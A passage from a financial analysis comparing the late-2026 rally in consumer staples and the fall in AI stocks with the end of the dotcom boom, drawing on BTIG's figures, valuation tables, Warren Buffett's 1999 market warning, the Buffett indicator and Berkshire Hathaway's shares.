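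Inflation and the Fed explain much of the rest. Yields rose on 10 November, for example, when the October inflation figures came out higher than expected. The cause matters for staples because investors who fear inflation have a reason to prefer a soap maker's shares to long-term bonds, even if nobody is borrowing to build data centers. A soap maker can raise its prices, while a bond's interest payments are fixed. The risk is that the soap maker's costs will rise faster than its prices.

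A higher yield also makes a bond more attractive to new buyers. In early December a ten-year Treasury paid about $5 a year on $100, while $100 of staples shares bought a claim on roughly $4 of expected annual profit. Treasuries were a poor refuge mainly for people who expected yields to keep rising. If the ten-year yield rose another half point within a year, the bond's price would fall by 3% to 4%, offsetting most of the year's interest.

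Short-term government debt paid close to 4% with hardly any risk to its price, so investors could avoid long-term bonds without buying shares. The large flows into ultra-short-term bond funds in November suggest that many did. MarketWatch's explanation is plausible for investors choosing between staples and long-term bonds, but it does not show why someone who only wanted safety would choose staples over short-term debt.

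Staples had risen before despite expectations of higher rates. On 23 June, they gained about 1.7% while the S&P 500 fell more than 1% during a worldwide sell-off in chip stocks, according to StockStory's *Campbell's, The Marzetti Company, and Colgate-Palmolive Shares Skyrocket* (2026). Investors were expecting tighter policy from Warsh at the time. One day is weak evidence, but it suggests that fear of losses in AI stocks can outweigh the usual effect of interest rates on staples.

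Energy was the only sector to beat staples in October, EconoTimes reports. This is some evidence against fear of a recession as the cause, since people use less oil in a recession, but the conflict with Iran may have affected energy share prices more. MarketWatch took the halving of silver prices as a sign of worry about a slowdown, but higher interest rates also hurt silver because it pays no interest.

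In October, bond yields rose and most sectors outside technology held up well, which fits a response to rising interest rates better than fear of a recession. The rise in yields is the stronger evidence. Investors who expect a recession usually expect the Fed to cut rates, so they buy Treasuries, which pushes yields down. The broad selling on 19 November fits fear of a recession better, but XLP gained only 2% in all of November.

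## How closely does it resemble the end of the dotcom boom?

Share prices in late 2026 moved much as they did after the Nasdaq Composite peaked on 10 March 2000, with technology falling and staples rising while the Federal Reserve raised interest rates. But valuations were very different. In March 2000 technology had a far higher valuation than staples, whose share prices had just collapsed. In October 2026 the two sectors' valuations were about the same, and staples were already near a record high.

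### Staples during the boom

Staples led the stock market in the 1980s and kept up with it for most of the 1990s, then fell far behind in the last phase of the dotcom boom. XLP, the staples fund, lost 14.3% in 1999 with dividends included, according to the website Total Real Returns, while the Nasdaq Composite gained 86%. The research firm Bespoke later wrote of staples that by March 2000 "there wasn't a lonelier place to be in the market," according to a repost on an investors' forum.

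Investors' neglect also reduced defensive stocks' share of the market's total value. At the dotcom peak, that share was the lowest it had ever been, as Thomas (2026) points out in *Tech Stocks vs Defensives*. He considers index investors heavily underexposed to these stocks in 2026 too. Staples in the S&P 500 had lagged again, gaining about 15% over 2023 and 2024 while the index's technology shares more than doubled, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices.

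### Procter & Gamble in March 2000

Procter & Gamble, the maker of Crest toothpaste and Tide detergent, lost 31% of its market value on 7 March 2000, at the height of the dotcom boom. The Nasdaq Composite passed 5,000 for the first time that same day. Star-Bulletin's *Dow falls 374; Nasdaq cracks 5,000, fades* (2000) reports that the company had warned of quarterly earnings of 64 or 65 cents a share, when analysts expected 78, and blamed the cost of raw materials and manufacturing.

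The warning cut expected profit for the quarter by about 17%, which does not by itself explain the 31% drop in the share price. If analysts cut their forecasts for the following year by the same 17%, investors must also have lowered the multiple of earnings they would pay by about 17% (0.83 × 0.83 = 0.69). They lowered it because a company they had owned for its reliability had turned out to be less reliable.

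Consumer-products shares fell further on 10 March, the day of the Nasdaq's record close, after the soap maker Dial issued a similar warning, according to ABC News' *Nasdaq Composite Closes at 5,048.62* (2000). Procter & Gamble's shares fell another 7% on 25 April, when the company reported an 18% drop in operating earnings. They were then about 45% below their high for the past year, according to CNNfn's *P&G's earnings tumble* (2000), which mentioned growing competition as well as costs.

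Procter & Gamble was among the leaders of the toothpaste rally in 2026, but its share price collapsed in 2000, which shows that staples companies can have profit shocks of their own. The collapse also explains much of the sector's subsequent recovery, which started from a very low point.

### Checking BTIG's figures

The broker BTIG calculated that staples rose 50% and technology fell 57% in the twelve months after the March 2000 peak. The technology figure is credible, as *Nasdaq's year of pain* (Ulick, 2001) reports that the Nasdaq Composite fell 59% over the same year. Ulick also reports good gains for food, drug and utility stocks.

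The staples figure needs explaining because the official index shows a much smaller gain for the calendar year. The table gives yearly returns, including dividends, from S&P Dow Jones Indices and Total Real Returns, and the last row compounds them.

| Year | Staples sector | XLP | Technology sector | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | +16.8% | +25.5% | −40.9% | −9.1% |
| 2001 | −6.4% | −9.9% | −25.9% | −11.9% |
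| 2002 | −4.3% | −20.1% | −37.4% | −22.1% |
| All three years | +4.7% | −9.6% | −72.6% | −37.6% |

Consumer staples could have gained both 16.8% in 2000 and 50% in the twelve months from 10 March 2000 if they fell sharply in the first ten weeks of the year. If the sector index began 2000 at 100, ended it at 116.8 and then hardly moved until March 2001, a 50% gain would mean it stood at about 78 on 10 March 2000. A 22% fall by that date is plausible given the collapse in Procter & Gamble's share price, though yearly figures cannot confirm it.

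On these numbers, more than half of the 50% gain BTIG cited recovered what staples had lost since New Year. Investors in October 2026 had no such loss to recover. XLP reached a record on 4 November, dividends included, and on 6 November it was up 18.2% for the year.

XLP and the sector index also differ, most of all for 2002, probably because the fund held drug companies as well as staples until that year. Using XLP would therefore make the 2000 rebound look larger than using food, soap and tobacco companies alone.

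Over the whole bear market, from 24 March 2000 to 9 October 2002, staples gained 24.2% while technology lost 82.4% and the S&P 500 lost 49.2%, according to a Standard & Poor's table reproduced in Fortune Financial Advisors' *Comparing Sector Performance During the Last Two Bear Markets*. If staples were up about 50% after one year and 24% after two and a half, they must have lost roughly a sixth of their value in between. XLP peaked on 28 December 2000 and fell 36% by March 2003. Staples were a very good investment for the first nine months after the market's peak, but buying them later mostly just limited losses.

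Utilities and health care both beat staples in 2000, gaining 57% and 37%, but utilities then lost about 30% in each of the next two years. Utilities may again be the weakest of the three defensive sectors if the AI boom ends, since some now depend on data centers.

Tobacco was another refuge. The Los Angeles Times' *Nasdaq Hammered to Start the New Year* (2001) lists tobacco shares, including Philip Morris, among the top performers of 2000. In 2026, only one of the company's two successors, Altria, was among the leaders.

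BTIG also found that staples had led technology by 33% over 30 days in 2026, and that comparable 30-day leads had occurred only between April 2000 and October 2001. This can't be tested with yearly returns, but Morgan Stanley's figures are consistent with it. Morgan Stanley called its own 26-point gap the largest in 25 years, a span that begins in November 2001, just after the period BTIG identified. The two firms were largely measuring the same fact, so their findings don't count as separate pieces of evidence.

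### The two episodes compared

| | From March 2000 | From October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology's forward P/E at the start | 48.3 | About 21 |
| Staples' forward P/E at the start | Far below technology's. Procter & Gamble cost roughly 23 times earnings after its collapse | About 22, slightly above technology's |
| Profits of the leading technology companies | 6 of the 20 largest Nasdaq companies were losing money | Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta were very profitable. Anthropic and CoreWeave were not |
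| How companies paid for the investment | Start-ups and telecom companies relied on new shares and bonds | Large companies used their profits and a growing amount of debt. Smaller ones relied on lenders and on Nvidia |
| Technology's weight in the S&P 500 | 32.9% | About 35% |
| Interest rates | The Fed was raising them, and began cutting in January 2001 | The Fed raised them in September, and economists expected another increase on 9 December |
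| Size of the fall | Nasdaq Composite down 34% after five weeks and 59% after a year. Nasdaq-100 down 83% at its low | Nasdaq-100 down a little over 20% at its low, after six weeks |

Yardeni QuickTakes' *Technology Now & Then* gives technology's ratio as 48.3 in mid-March 2000. Other data put it as high as 55, and both figures are more than double the October 2026 ratio. The estimate for Procter & Gamble divides its $60 share price by four times its quarterly earnings of about 64.5 cents. This is rough because earnings vary from quarter to quarter.

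That estimate also shows that staples were cheap in 2000 in relative terms. Procter & Gamble traded at 23 times earnings, about the same multiple as the staples sector on 20 October 2026, but that was less than half the multiple for technology, and its share price was lower than it had been a few months earlier. In October 2026 staples were not cheap compared with either technology or their own recent prices.

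Technology's weight in the index is the closest match between the two columns, but earnings supported more of that weight in 2026 than in 2000. On 5 November 2026 the index traded at 17.9 times expected earnings and technology at 17.1 times, so technology's 35% of the market's value corresponded to about 37% of expected earnings (35% × 17.9 ÷ 17.1). In 2000 technology's share of earnings never rose above 17.6%, according to Yardeni QuickTakes' *Comparative Tech Wrecks*. Its profits would have had to roughly double, with all other sectors' profits flat, to justify its weight at an ordinary P/E.

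The 35% also leaves out Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, so the index depends on technology even more in 2026 than the weights suggest.

Share prices fell faster in 2000. On 14 April the Nasdaq Composite lost 9.67%, according to Crossing Wall Street's *The Nasdaq Plunge 15 Years On* (2015). The index then recovered to more than 4,000 by 20 June and stayed near that level until early September, and many investors thought the worst was over. By October 2002 the Nasdaq-100 had lost 82.9%, according to Crossing Wall Street's *The Nasdaq 100 Seven Years On* (2007). The rebound after Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia in November 2026 could therefore precede a much larger decline or mark the end of the current one.

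### The case for the parallel

People compared AI with the dotcom boom well before staples rallied. In October 2025 the Bank of England warned that stretched share valuations were "comparable to the peak of the dotcom bubble." Ray Dalio, founder of the hedge fund firm Bridgewater Associates, said in August 2026 that the AI bubble was nearing the levels of 1929 and 2000. Lichtenberg cites both and adds that investors buying toothpaste companies are trading as if they remember how the dotcom boom ended.

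The Bank's comparison used prices relative to past earnings, and by that measure American shares looked very expensive both then and a year later. Neither the Bank nor Dalio forecast when shares would fall. The S&P 500 stood at about 6,750 when the Bank published its warning and reached its record of about 7,817 almost exactly a year later. On 4 December 2026, after two months of selling, it was still about 8% above its level on the day of the warning. Warren Buffett's article in Fortune in November 1999 came less than four months before the dotcom peak, but no one could have planned that timing.

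A better argument for the parallel comes from how the earlier boom ended. In *The Stock Market* (2001), Simon Kwan, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, described a self-reinforcing cycle. Business investment in information technology grew 22.7% a year between 1995 and 2000, after inflation, compared with 5.1% for other investment. At those rates, IT investment nearly tripled in five years, while other investment rose by about 28%. The spending raised technology companies' profits, the profits attracted investors, and the investors' money paid for more equipment. Established companies also bought equipment because they feared falling behind, and Kwan notes that some of the investment had very little to do with what consumers wanted.

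The cycle then reversed. Companies found they had more capacity than they could use and ordered less, so their suppliers missed profit forecasts. Investors demanded higher returns or stopped lending. Firms that had depended on outside money went bankrupt, and the sale of their used equipment cut manufacturers' orders further.

Several parts of this account fit 2026. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave depend on lenders, and one that went bankrupt would have many chips to sell. Nvidia supports some of its customers, much as Lucent and other equipment makers lent money to their telephone company customers in the late 1990s. Anthropic went public in November, though it did so during a rout, whereas new share issues in the dotcom boom peaked at the top of the market, in the first quarter of 2000.

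Shares fell in a different order in 2026. In 2000 internet companies fell first, and Amazon had peaked as early as 1999. Ulick reports that some of the suppliers held up much longer, the fiber-optics company JDS Uniphase until September and the data-storage company EMC until early winter. In 2026 chipmakers were among the first to fall and among those that fell furthest, so investors may have been anticipating the cut in orders this time instead of waiting for it, though they may have been wrong to expect one.

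The Fed was also raising interest rates in both periods. Ulick writes that many analysts in early 2000 thought higher rates could not hurt technology companies, and that they turned out to be wrong the following year. The Fed raised its rate from 4.75% to 6.5% between June 1999 and May 2000. By December 2026 it had raised rates only once in the new round, but borrowing mattered more to some of the companies involved than it had in 2000.

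After those increases, the Fed cut its rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001, but technology shares still lost 26% that year and 37% the next. Kwan had warned in June 2001 that lower rates were unlikely to revive technology spending quickly if the problem was too much equipment. Ben Emons's trade, a bet that eventual rate cuts will bring short-term rates down faster than long-term ones, would have made money then. But an investor who bought AI stocks in the hope of rate cuts could do badly if the parallel holds.

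### The case against

Ed Yardeni argued in June 2026 that share prices had risen because of earnings, not because of higher multiples as in the late 1990s. Technology's forward P/E supports his argument. It rose from 30.0 at the start of 1999 to 48.3 in March 2000, which by itself would have raised share prices 61%. In the year before the October 2026 peak, it fell from 32 to about 21 while prices rose.

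MSCI's *Feeling Déjà Vu After 25 Years?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion, finding that the best-performing stocks of the time were more profitable than those of 2000, had grown faster and had lower valuations. The comparison dates from March 2025, before most of the borrowing that worried investors in 2026. It still describes the largest companies well, but not the neoclouds or the AI developers.

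A lower multiple leaves less room for a fall. In 2000 technology's multiple could halve to about 24, roughly the multiple of the whole S&P 500 in the summer of 1999. Halving from 21 in October 2026 would leave it between 10 and 11, far below the rest of the market. Even after that halving, expected earnings would have to drop by about 65% to repeat the 82% decline of 2000–2002.

Fast-growing earnings did not protect technology stocks in 2000, though. Kwan found that technology companies' total earnings grew 38% a year between 1998 and 2000, nearly doubling. Earnings growth at S&P 500 companies averaged 21% a year. The technology earnings were real, but they came from a burst of spending that customers could not sustain. Jeremy Siegel, a finance professor at the Wharton School, told Ulick in March 2001 that the sell-off was a rational response to quickly weakening profits.

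Yardeni's argument is therefore a good reason to think that investors in 2026 were not irrational in the way they were in 1999, but a weaker reason to think that technology shares were safe. If AI spending was excessive, earnings were inflated, and the price-to-earnings multiple was low because investors suspected this. The dispute is over whether customers will keep buying chips at this rate, which cannot be determined from the dotcom boom.

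Yardeni QuickTakes' *CONSUMER STAPLES*, from the spring of 2026, advised holding less of the sector than its weight in the index, because staples were more expensive than the market and grew slowly. But it conceded that staples could prove a haven if AI enthusiasm was feeding a bubble that burst. At that point staples had gained 6.5% for the year, compared with 10.7% for the S&P 500.

### Closer to 1998 than to 2000?

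Staples had been expensive for months by October. Shashwat Chauhan of Reuters reported on 13 March 2026 that a rally early in the year had pushed the sector's forward P/E to its highest since June 1999. Investors had also been leaving technology during that rally, out of concern about heavy AI spending. By March they were losing interest in staples because the shares were expensive and the earnings outlook was worsening.

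If staples in early 2026 were at their most expensive since June 1999, they must have been cheaper in March 2000 than in early 2026. Emons's valuation gap was the widest since 1998, so by valuation the nearest precedents for late 2026 are 1998 and the first half of 1999, before the last and wildest part of the boom.

That precedent supports the opposite conclusion from BTIG's. An investment of $10,000 in XLP at the start of 1999 was worth about $8,570 at the end of the year, while the same amount in the Nasdaq Composite grew to $18,600. Staples became a bargain only after that loss and a further one in early 2000.

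This doesn't make a new technology boom likely in 2027. Technology's forward P/E was 30 at the start of 1999 and about 17 at the end of November 2026, so 1998 is a poor match as well. Which of the two precedents fits better depends on whether one compares price movements or valuations.

### What one earlier case can show

By BTIG's measure, staples had led by this much in only one earlier period, when technology shares fell a long way. That single case shows that a large lead for staples can coincide with a fall in technology shares, but it is very weak evidence of how often this happens.

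If technology crashed after only one in five such leads, there would still be a 20% chance that the first one on record came before a crash, giving a perfect record of one out of one. At a 5% significance level, that single case could not rule out any crash rate above 5%.

BTIG's period contains 18 months of overlapping 30-day windows, but they don't count as separate cases because they all belong to the same bear market. A large lead for staples near the start of the period was followed by much bigger losses in technology stocks than one near the end. By mid-April 2000 the Nasdaq Composite was 34% below its peak and would still lose two-thirds of its remaining value. After the attacks of September 2001 it was 72% below its peak and would lose only about a fifth of what was left before reaching its low in October 2002.

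A similar signal had already failed in 2026. Early in the year, staples gained more than 1% over two days while technology lost at least 1% on each day. Market Index, an Australian financial website, reported a trader's finding that this had happened only once before, in 2000, just before the dotcom bust. But the Nasdaq-100 went on to set a record in October, so anyone who sold technology shares because of the signal would have missed months of gains.

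Analysts can also compare staples with chipmakers, the Nasdaq-100 or the technology sector, over two days, 30 days or a quarter, and they tend to publish the most striking comparison. If 20 independent measures each had a 5% chance of resembling 2000 by luck, the chance that at least one would do so would be 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real measures overlap, so the true figure would be lower, and BTIG's finding is less arbitrary than a two-day pattern. Still, a match found by searching is weaker evidence than one predicted in advance. Studies of many booms in many countries are a better guide to the odds.

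The parallel is more convincing if the causes match as well as the prices, and the most useful evidence about causes is what companies report about orders and profits. In 2000, the flood of profit warnings began only around early November, eight months after the peak, and eventually included warnings from Intel, Microsoft, Oracle and Sun Microsystems. In the autumn of 2026, companies were still beating analysts' estimates, though by the narrowest margin in about four years. Only two months had passed since the October record, so the absence of a similar flood was weak evidence against the parallel.

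## What did Warren Buffett warn of, and does it apply here?

In 1999 Warren Buffett warned that investors expected far too much from American shares as a whole. He neither predicted when prices would fall nor recommended consumer staples. Much of his reasoning still applies to late 2026, when American shares were worth more than twice the country's yearly output and investors were paying for AI, which may not reward most of them. But American companies keep a much larger part of that output as profit than Buffett thought possible, so the ratio of share values to output, his best-known measure, overstates how extreme the market was.

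### What returns depend on

Buffett rarely discussed the stock market in general, but he did in several talks in 1999. His friend Carol Loomis, a writer at Fortune, turned the talks into an article, *Mr. Buffett on the stock market* (Buffett and Loomis, 1999), which compared two 17-year periods. The interest rates in the table come from the sequel, *Warren Buffett on the stock market* (Buffett, 2001).

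| | End of 1964 to end of 1981 | End of 1981 to end of 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | 874 to 875 | 875 to 9,181 |
| US output, including inflation | Nearly quintupled | Less than tripled |
| Long-term government interest rate | 4.2% to 13.7% | 13.7% to 5.1% |
| After-tax profits as a share of output | Close to the bottom of their usual range by 1981 | From 3.5% in 1982 to almost 6% |

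Shares did far better after 1981 than before, even though the economy grew more slowly. Buffett explained this mainly by interest rates and profits. At an interest rate of 13%, a dollar due in ten years is worth 29 cents today, and at 4% it is worth 68 cents. Falling rates therefore made future profits more valuable, while companies were also keeping more of the country's output as profit. Later, people bought shares simply because others had made money on them.

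By 1999 investors expected this to continue. In a survey that July, those with more than 20 years of experience expected returns of 12.9% a year over the next decade, and those with less than five years expected 22.6%. Buffett replied that share values cannot grow faster than profits forever, nor profits faster than output. If output grew 5% a year for 17 years, it would be 2.3 times as large. Shares that rose 12.9% a year over the same period would be worth 7.9 times as much, so their value relative to output would more than triple.

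Buffett saw two ways for investors as a group to do better than the economy. Interest rates could halve from about 6% to 3%, which would almost double share values, or profits could stay well above 6% of output. He thought only a wild optimist would expect profits to stay that high, because competitors would undercut very profitable companies and voters would object to companies taking a growing share of output.

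Investors were also paying a lot for existing profits. The 500 companies on Fortune's list earned $334 billion in 1998 and were worth $9.9 trillion in March 1999, nearly 30 times as much. Buffett estimated that their shareholders spent $100 billion a year on commissions, fund fees and advice. That left them less than $250 billion, a return of under 2.5% on the shares' market value.

### Cars and airlines

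Some investors in 1999 accepted that the market was expensive but thought they could pick the winners of the internet. Buffett answered with the history of two earlier industries. The United States once had at least 2,000 makes of car, but by the 1990s it had only three car companies, and he did not think much of those as investments. An investor who put $1 into each of 2,000 makes and lost everything on all but three would have needed those three to return $667 each to break even. The actual losses were smaller, because companies such as General Motors bought some of the others.

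Airlines did no better. Buffett listed 129 that had filed for bankruptcy in 20 years, and said American airlines as a whole had made no money from the start of aviation to 1992.

An industry can be this useful and this unprofitable because competition forces companies to pass the benefits on to customers. Suppose a new plane saves an airline $20 a passenger. The first airline to fly it keeps most of the $20. Once its rivals have the same plane, one of them cuts fares to fill seats and the others have to follow. Passengers end up with the $20, and the airlines still owe the money they borrowed for the planes. Buffett therefore looked for companies with a moat, his term for an advantage that competitors could not copy for a long time.

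This argument applies most directly to neoclouds such as CoreWeave. They rent out much the same Nvidia chips, so customers have little reason to pay one company more than another. They also often borrow money to buy those chips. AI developers are at risk too if several offer models of similar quality. Nvidia is a harder case, because it was already earning enormous profits in 2026. Buffett's test would be how long its rivals need to match its chips.

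Buffett also joked that his family should have bet against horses, whose number in the United States fell from 21 million in 1900 to 5 million in 1998. The losers from a new technology can be easier to identify than the winners. Toothpaste makers are unlikely to be hurt by AI, which is a reasonable argument for owning them, though not one Buffett made.

### How good was his forecast?

Buffett thought the most likely return over the next 17 years was 6% a year after costs, assuming 2% inflation and steady interest rates. He explained in 2001 that this meant about 7% before costs.

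Loomis (2016), in *Surprise! Warren Buffett turns out to be more prescient about stocks*, checked Buffett's forecast when the 17 years were up and judged it generally accurate. The Dow had returned 5.9% a year, including dividends. But the Dow covers only 30 companies, and the S&P 500 returned less, about 4.5% a year compounded from 2000 to 2016.

| | Return per year | $10,000 after 17 years |
|---|---|---|
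| Experienced investors' expectation in 1999 | 12.9% | $78,700 |
| Buffett's forecast, before costs | 7% | $31,600 |
| Buffett's forecast, after costs | 6% | $26,900 |
| Dow, before costs | 5.9% | $26,500 |
| S&P 500, before costs | 4.5% | $21,200 |

Buffett was therefore too optimistic, though much less so than the people in the survey. His error is surprising because both developments he had thought unlikely took place. By late 2016 the interest rate on 30-year government bonds was about 3%, and profits were well above 6% of output. The economy grew more slowly than he had assumed, at just under 4% a year including inflation, but that explains only part of the shortfall. Shares were so expensive in 1999 that even falling interest rates and record profits could not produce a good return.

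The forecast was also no help with timing. Buffett told his audience that he would not predict the market's next moves, because prices can stay out of line with value for a very long time. The Nasdaq Composite rose by roughly half between the article's publication in November 1999 and its peak in March 2000. In 2001, Buffett wrote that he never had "the faintest idea" what shares would do over the next six months or two years.

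### The Buffett indicator in late 2026

The Buffett indicator comes from the 2001 article. Buffett divided the market value of all publicly traded American shares by US gross national product (GNP), and called the ratio probably the best single measure of valuations at any moment. GNP counts the income of a country's residents and companies, including what they earn abroad. Most people now use gross domestic product (GDP) instead, which counts what the country produces within its borders. For the United States, the two differ by about 1% at most.

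He wrote that buying shares was likely to work very well if the ratio fell to 70% or 80%, and that investors were "playing with fire" as it approached 200%. The ratio had reached nearly 190% in March 2000 and was down to 133% when he wrote. He raised his forecast for long-term returns to about 7% a year after costs. The forecast was again close but slightly high, since the S&P 500 returned about 6.8% a year before costs over the 17 years to the end of 2018.

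By mid-2026 the ratio was well above his upper threshold. *The Buffett indicator is flashing a massive warning* (Peck, 2026) put it at a record 238.4% for the second quarter, while Current Market Valuation's *Buffett Indicator Shows Stock Market is Strongly Overvalued* gave 244%. The two sources count slightly different sets of shares.

The indicator was about 232% on 4 December, if other American shares had fallen as much as the S&P 500. American companies were worth $78.7 trillion on 30 September, according to Siblis Research's *Total market value of the U.S. stock market*. Yearly output was about $32.06 trillion in the middle of the year, by Current Market Valuation's figures. It grew at an annual rate of 6.2% in the third quarter before adjusting for inflation, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). That puts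 output at about $32.55 trillion and the indicator at 242% at the end of September. The S&P 500 then fell about 4% by 4 December, and an equal fall across the market would have cut its value to about $75.6 trillion.

Siblis's figure for the end of 2001, about 130%, is close to Buffett's, so its data can be compared with his thresholds. After two months of selling, the market was still far above the level he had called "playing with fire". With output unchanged, stocks would have had to fall by about two-thirds to bring the ratio down to 80%.

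The indicator has been a poor guide to when to buy or sell. It last ended a year near 80% in 2008, and an investor who waited for that level to return would have missed a fivefold rise in the market's value. It also passed 200% in 2021, according to Peck's figures. Shares fell sharply in 2022, but by the end of 2024 the market was worth 19% more than at the end of 2021.

The ratio also doesn't distinguish AI stocks from staples. If chipmakers lose $1 trillion of market value and food companies gain $1 trillion, the ratio stays the same, so it isn't evidence for or against a toothpaste rally.

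### Is 232% as bad as it looks?

Many American companies make much of their money abroad, and those profits raise share prices without adding much to American output. If a company earns $10 billion abroad and investors pay 20 times its profits, those earnings add $200 billion to the market's value but nothing to GDP and at most $10 billion to GNP. Siblis Research's *Market cap to GNI (GDP) ratios by country* recommends national income as the better denominator, because it includes income from abroad and is closer to Buffett's original, but using it corrects very little of this problem. Comparing American companies with world output avoids the problem. Peck cites an estimate from the investment firm Distillate Capital that the S&P 500 was worth about 60% of global GDP, which was also a record. Foreign business therefore explains part of the indicator's rise since 2001 but not the record itself.

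Companies joining or leaving the stock exchange also change the ratio. At the level of output in late 2026, a private company worth $1 trillion would add about 3 percentage points by going public, even if no existing share became more expensive. Anthropic's listing in November raised the ratio in this way, but the estimate of 232% leaves it out. Private buyers have taken many companies off the exchange since the 1990s, which lowers the ratio. These changes make comparisons over decades less exact, but they don't show that the indicator is too high.

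In 2017, when the indicator was also high, Buffett remained optimistic because low interest rates made shares look cheap, as Peck recalls. Ten-year government bonds paid less than 2.5% then. In early December 2026 they paid about 5%, roughly what they paid when Buffett wrote the 2001 article. By his reasoning, investors in 2026 should have been willing to pay less for the same profits than in 2017.

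The strongest objection is that profits have grown as a share of output. Buffett had found that after-tax profits were usually between 4% and 6.5% of output. Peck reports that they had just reached a record 13%, and argues that if companies take a larger share of output, their stocks should be worth more relative to it. The indicator is the stock market's value divided by output, so dividing it by the profit share gives a rough price-to-earnings ratio for the whole country.

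| | Buffett indicator | Profits as a share of output | Market value per dollar of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2000 | Nearly 190% | Just under 6% | About $32 |
| Late 2001 | 133% | About 5% | About $27 |
| December 2026 | About 232% | 13% | About $18 |

These ratios are too low in all three rows because the profits include those of unlisted companies. If the 13% is before tax, the last ratio should be closer to $22. Either way, investors were paying much less for a dollar of profit than in 2000, and the larger profit share explains the whole rise in the indicator since then.

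The main risk is therefore that profits fall. If they fell to 9% of output and investors still paid $18 per dollar of profit, the indicator would drop to about 160% and shares would lose nearly a third of their value. Buffett expected competition and politics to cause such a fall, but for most of the following quarter century he was wrong. He may yet be right, especially since part of the profits comes from AI spending, which accounting rules count sooner as revenue than as cost. Haver Analytics, a data company, considers high multiples of already extraordinary profits the real problem and thinks only an AI-driven golden age could justify such share prices.

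Buffett's 1999 method gives a rough estimate of the returns investors could expect from this starting point. Suppose output grows 5% a year, dividends add 1.2 percentage points, and neither the profit share nor the price-earnings multiple changes. Shares then return 6.2% a year before costs, only a little more than a ten-year government bond. If profits instead fall from 13% to 9% of output over 17 years, the return drops by about 2.1 points a year to about 4%, less than the bond. These returns would be disappointing, but they do not imply a crash.

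Liaquat Ahamed, who has written two books on financial crises, told Peck that the indicator measures how vulnerable the economy is to the stock market. When shares are worth 232% of yearly output, a 10% fall destroys wealth equal to 23% of output. In late 2001, the same fall would have destroyed 13%. If people spend 3 cents less for each dollar they lose (an assumed figure), spending falls by 0.7% of output instead of 0.4%. Ahamed added that a decline would have to last to have much effect, and the market's fall in 2022 did not cause a recession. His reading doesn't depend on whether shares are overpriced, so the objection about profits doesn't apply to it.

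### Berkshire's shares in 2000 and 2026

Buffett took control of Berkshire Hathaway, a struggling textile company, in 1965 and turned it into a group of insurers and other businesses with a large portfolio of shares. At the end of 1999 that portfolio was worth about $37 billion, with roughly two-fifths of it in two consumer companies. Coca-Cola was the largest holding, at nearly $12 billion, and Gillette, which made razors and Oral-B toothbrushes, accounted for another $4 billion.

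Those brands did not protect Berkshire's shares during the boom. The shares lost about 20% in 1999, while the S&P 500 returned 21%. On 10 March 2000, the day the Nasdaq closed at a record, they fell to about $41,000, roughly half their 1998 high, but they ended the year at $71,000. From 2000 through 2002 they gained 29.7% while the S&P 500 lost 37.6%, according to 经济解剖室's *AI行情这么火爆，没了巴菲特的伯克希尔还能跑赢标普500吗？* (2026), a Chinese commentary. Like staples, Berkshire was a good refuge partly because many investors had sold it just before.

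Berkshire's shares were at a record when Buffett announced in May 2025 that he would retire as chief executive. Its Class B shares, the cheaper of its two kinds, then cost about $540. By the end of September 2026 they had fallen about 8%, to $497.95, while the S&P 500 had risen by about a third. Greg Abel succeeded him in January 2026.

Berkshire's shares recovered as AI stocks fell. They rose 8.9% in October, to $542.49 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Berkshire Class B Shares Gain 8.9% in October as Tech Stocks Retreat*), and another 5% in the first week of November, the market's worst week since April 2025 (Phillips, 2026, *Warren Buffett's Berkshire Rose 5% in the Market's Worst Week*). They soon set a record (EconoTimes, 2026, *Berkshire Class B Hits All-Time High as S&P 500 Falls 3.7%*), and by 25 November they were up 15% for the year (Moadel, 2026, *Berkshire Hathaway Is Up 15% in 2026*).

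Berkshire's appeal came more from its cash than from its exposure to consumer staples. It held about $365 billion in cash, close to a third of its market value. Cash does not lose value when AI stocks fall, and at an interest rate of 4% it would earn Berkshire more than $14 billion a year. A rise in short-term rates hurts most companies, but it would add to that income.

However, Berkshire's own portfolio also lost value in the sell-off, according to *Berkshire Hathaway stock is a haven again as investors flee AI bloodbath* (Ma, 2026). The company had not prepared by buying defensive stocks on a large scale either. In the third quarter it bought $2.4 billion of shares and sold about $2.8 billion, both tiny amounts compared with its cash.

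Buffett died on 1 December 2026 at 96. Berkshire announced that he had died peacefully and gave no cause (Hanson, 2026, *Warren Buffett, billionaire Berkshire Hathaway icon, dead at 96*). Berkshire's shares rose 0.4% the next day, according to Lichtenberg. Investors had known for a year and a half that he was leaving, and his death had little effect on the company's profits or cash.

### Fortune's use of the warning

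Lichtenberg writes that Buffett "called the last one, in *Fortune*." Buffett did predict the poor returns that followed, but the phrase could mislead readers into thinking he predicted the crash of 2000. He refused to make that kind of prediction.

Buffett warned Fortune's readers in November 1999, when investors were selling consumer staples to buy technology. The summary of Lichtenberg's article also says that he did so the last time investors fled to staples, but that flight came later. His warning concerned the price of shares in general, so it also applied to soap companies if they were too expensive.

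Buffett's argument about costs also counts against the toothpaste rally as a strategy for investors as a group. When they trade shares of chipmakers and soap makers with each other, the companies earn no more, and brokers take a fee on each trade. In 2016 Buffett told Loomis that people who bought a cheap S&P 500 index fund and did nothing would, as a group, do better than those who paid professionals high fees. Someone who followed that advice in late 2026 had about 35% of their money in technology and kept it there.

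Buffett does not appear to have said publicly whether AI stocks were too expensive. At Berkshire's 2024 annual meeting, he compared AI itself to nuclear weapons and worried that it would help fraudsters. But in November 2025, while he was still chief executive, Berkshire disclosed a stake worth more than $4 billion in Alphabet, a large AI stock. It is unclear from the disclosure whether he or one of his deputies chose it.

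Buffett was more explicit about paying too much for staples. Berkshire helped finance the 2015 merger that created the food company Kraft Heinz, whose shares later lost most of their value as shoppers turned to other brands. In 2019 he admitted that Berkshire had overpaid for Kraft.

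## Have earlier moves into staples predicted what came next?

Earlier moves into staples have been a poor guide to what AI stocks would do next. After the most recent one, in early 2026, technology shares fell for about another month and then climbed to records. Staples led the market during the worst bear markets since 1988, but they have led it far more often when there was no bear market. Studies of industry booms are more useful. They have found that a very steep rise in share prices makes a crash more likely, but they are little help in predicting when it will come.

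### December 2025 and early 2026

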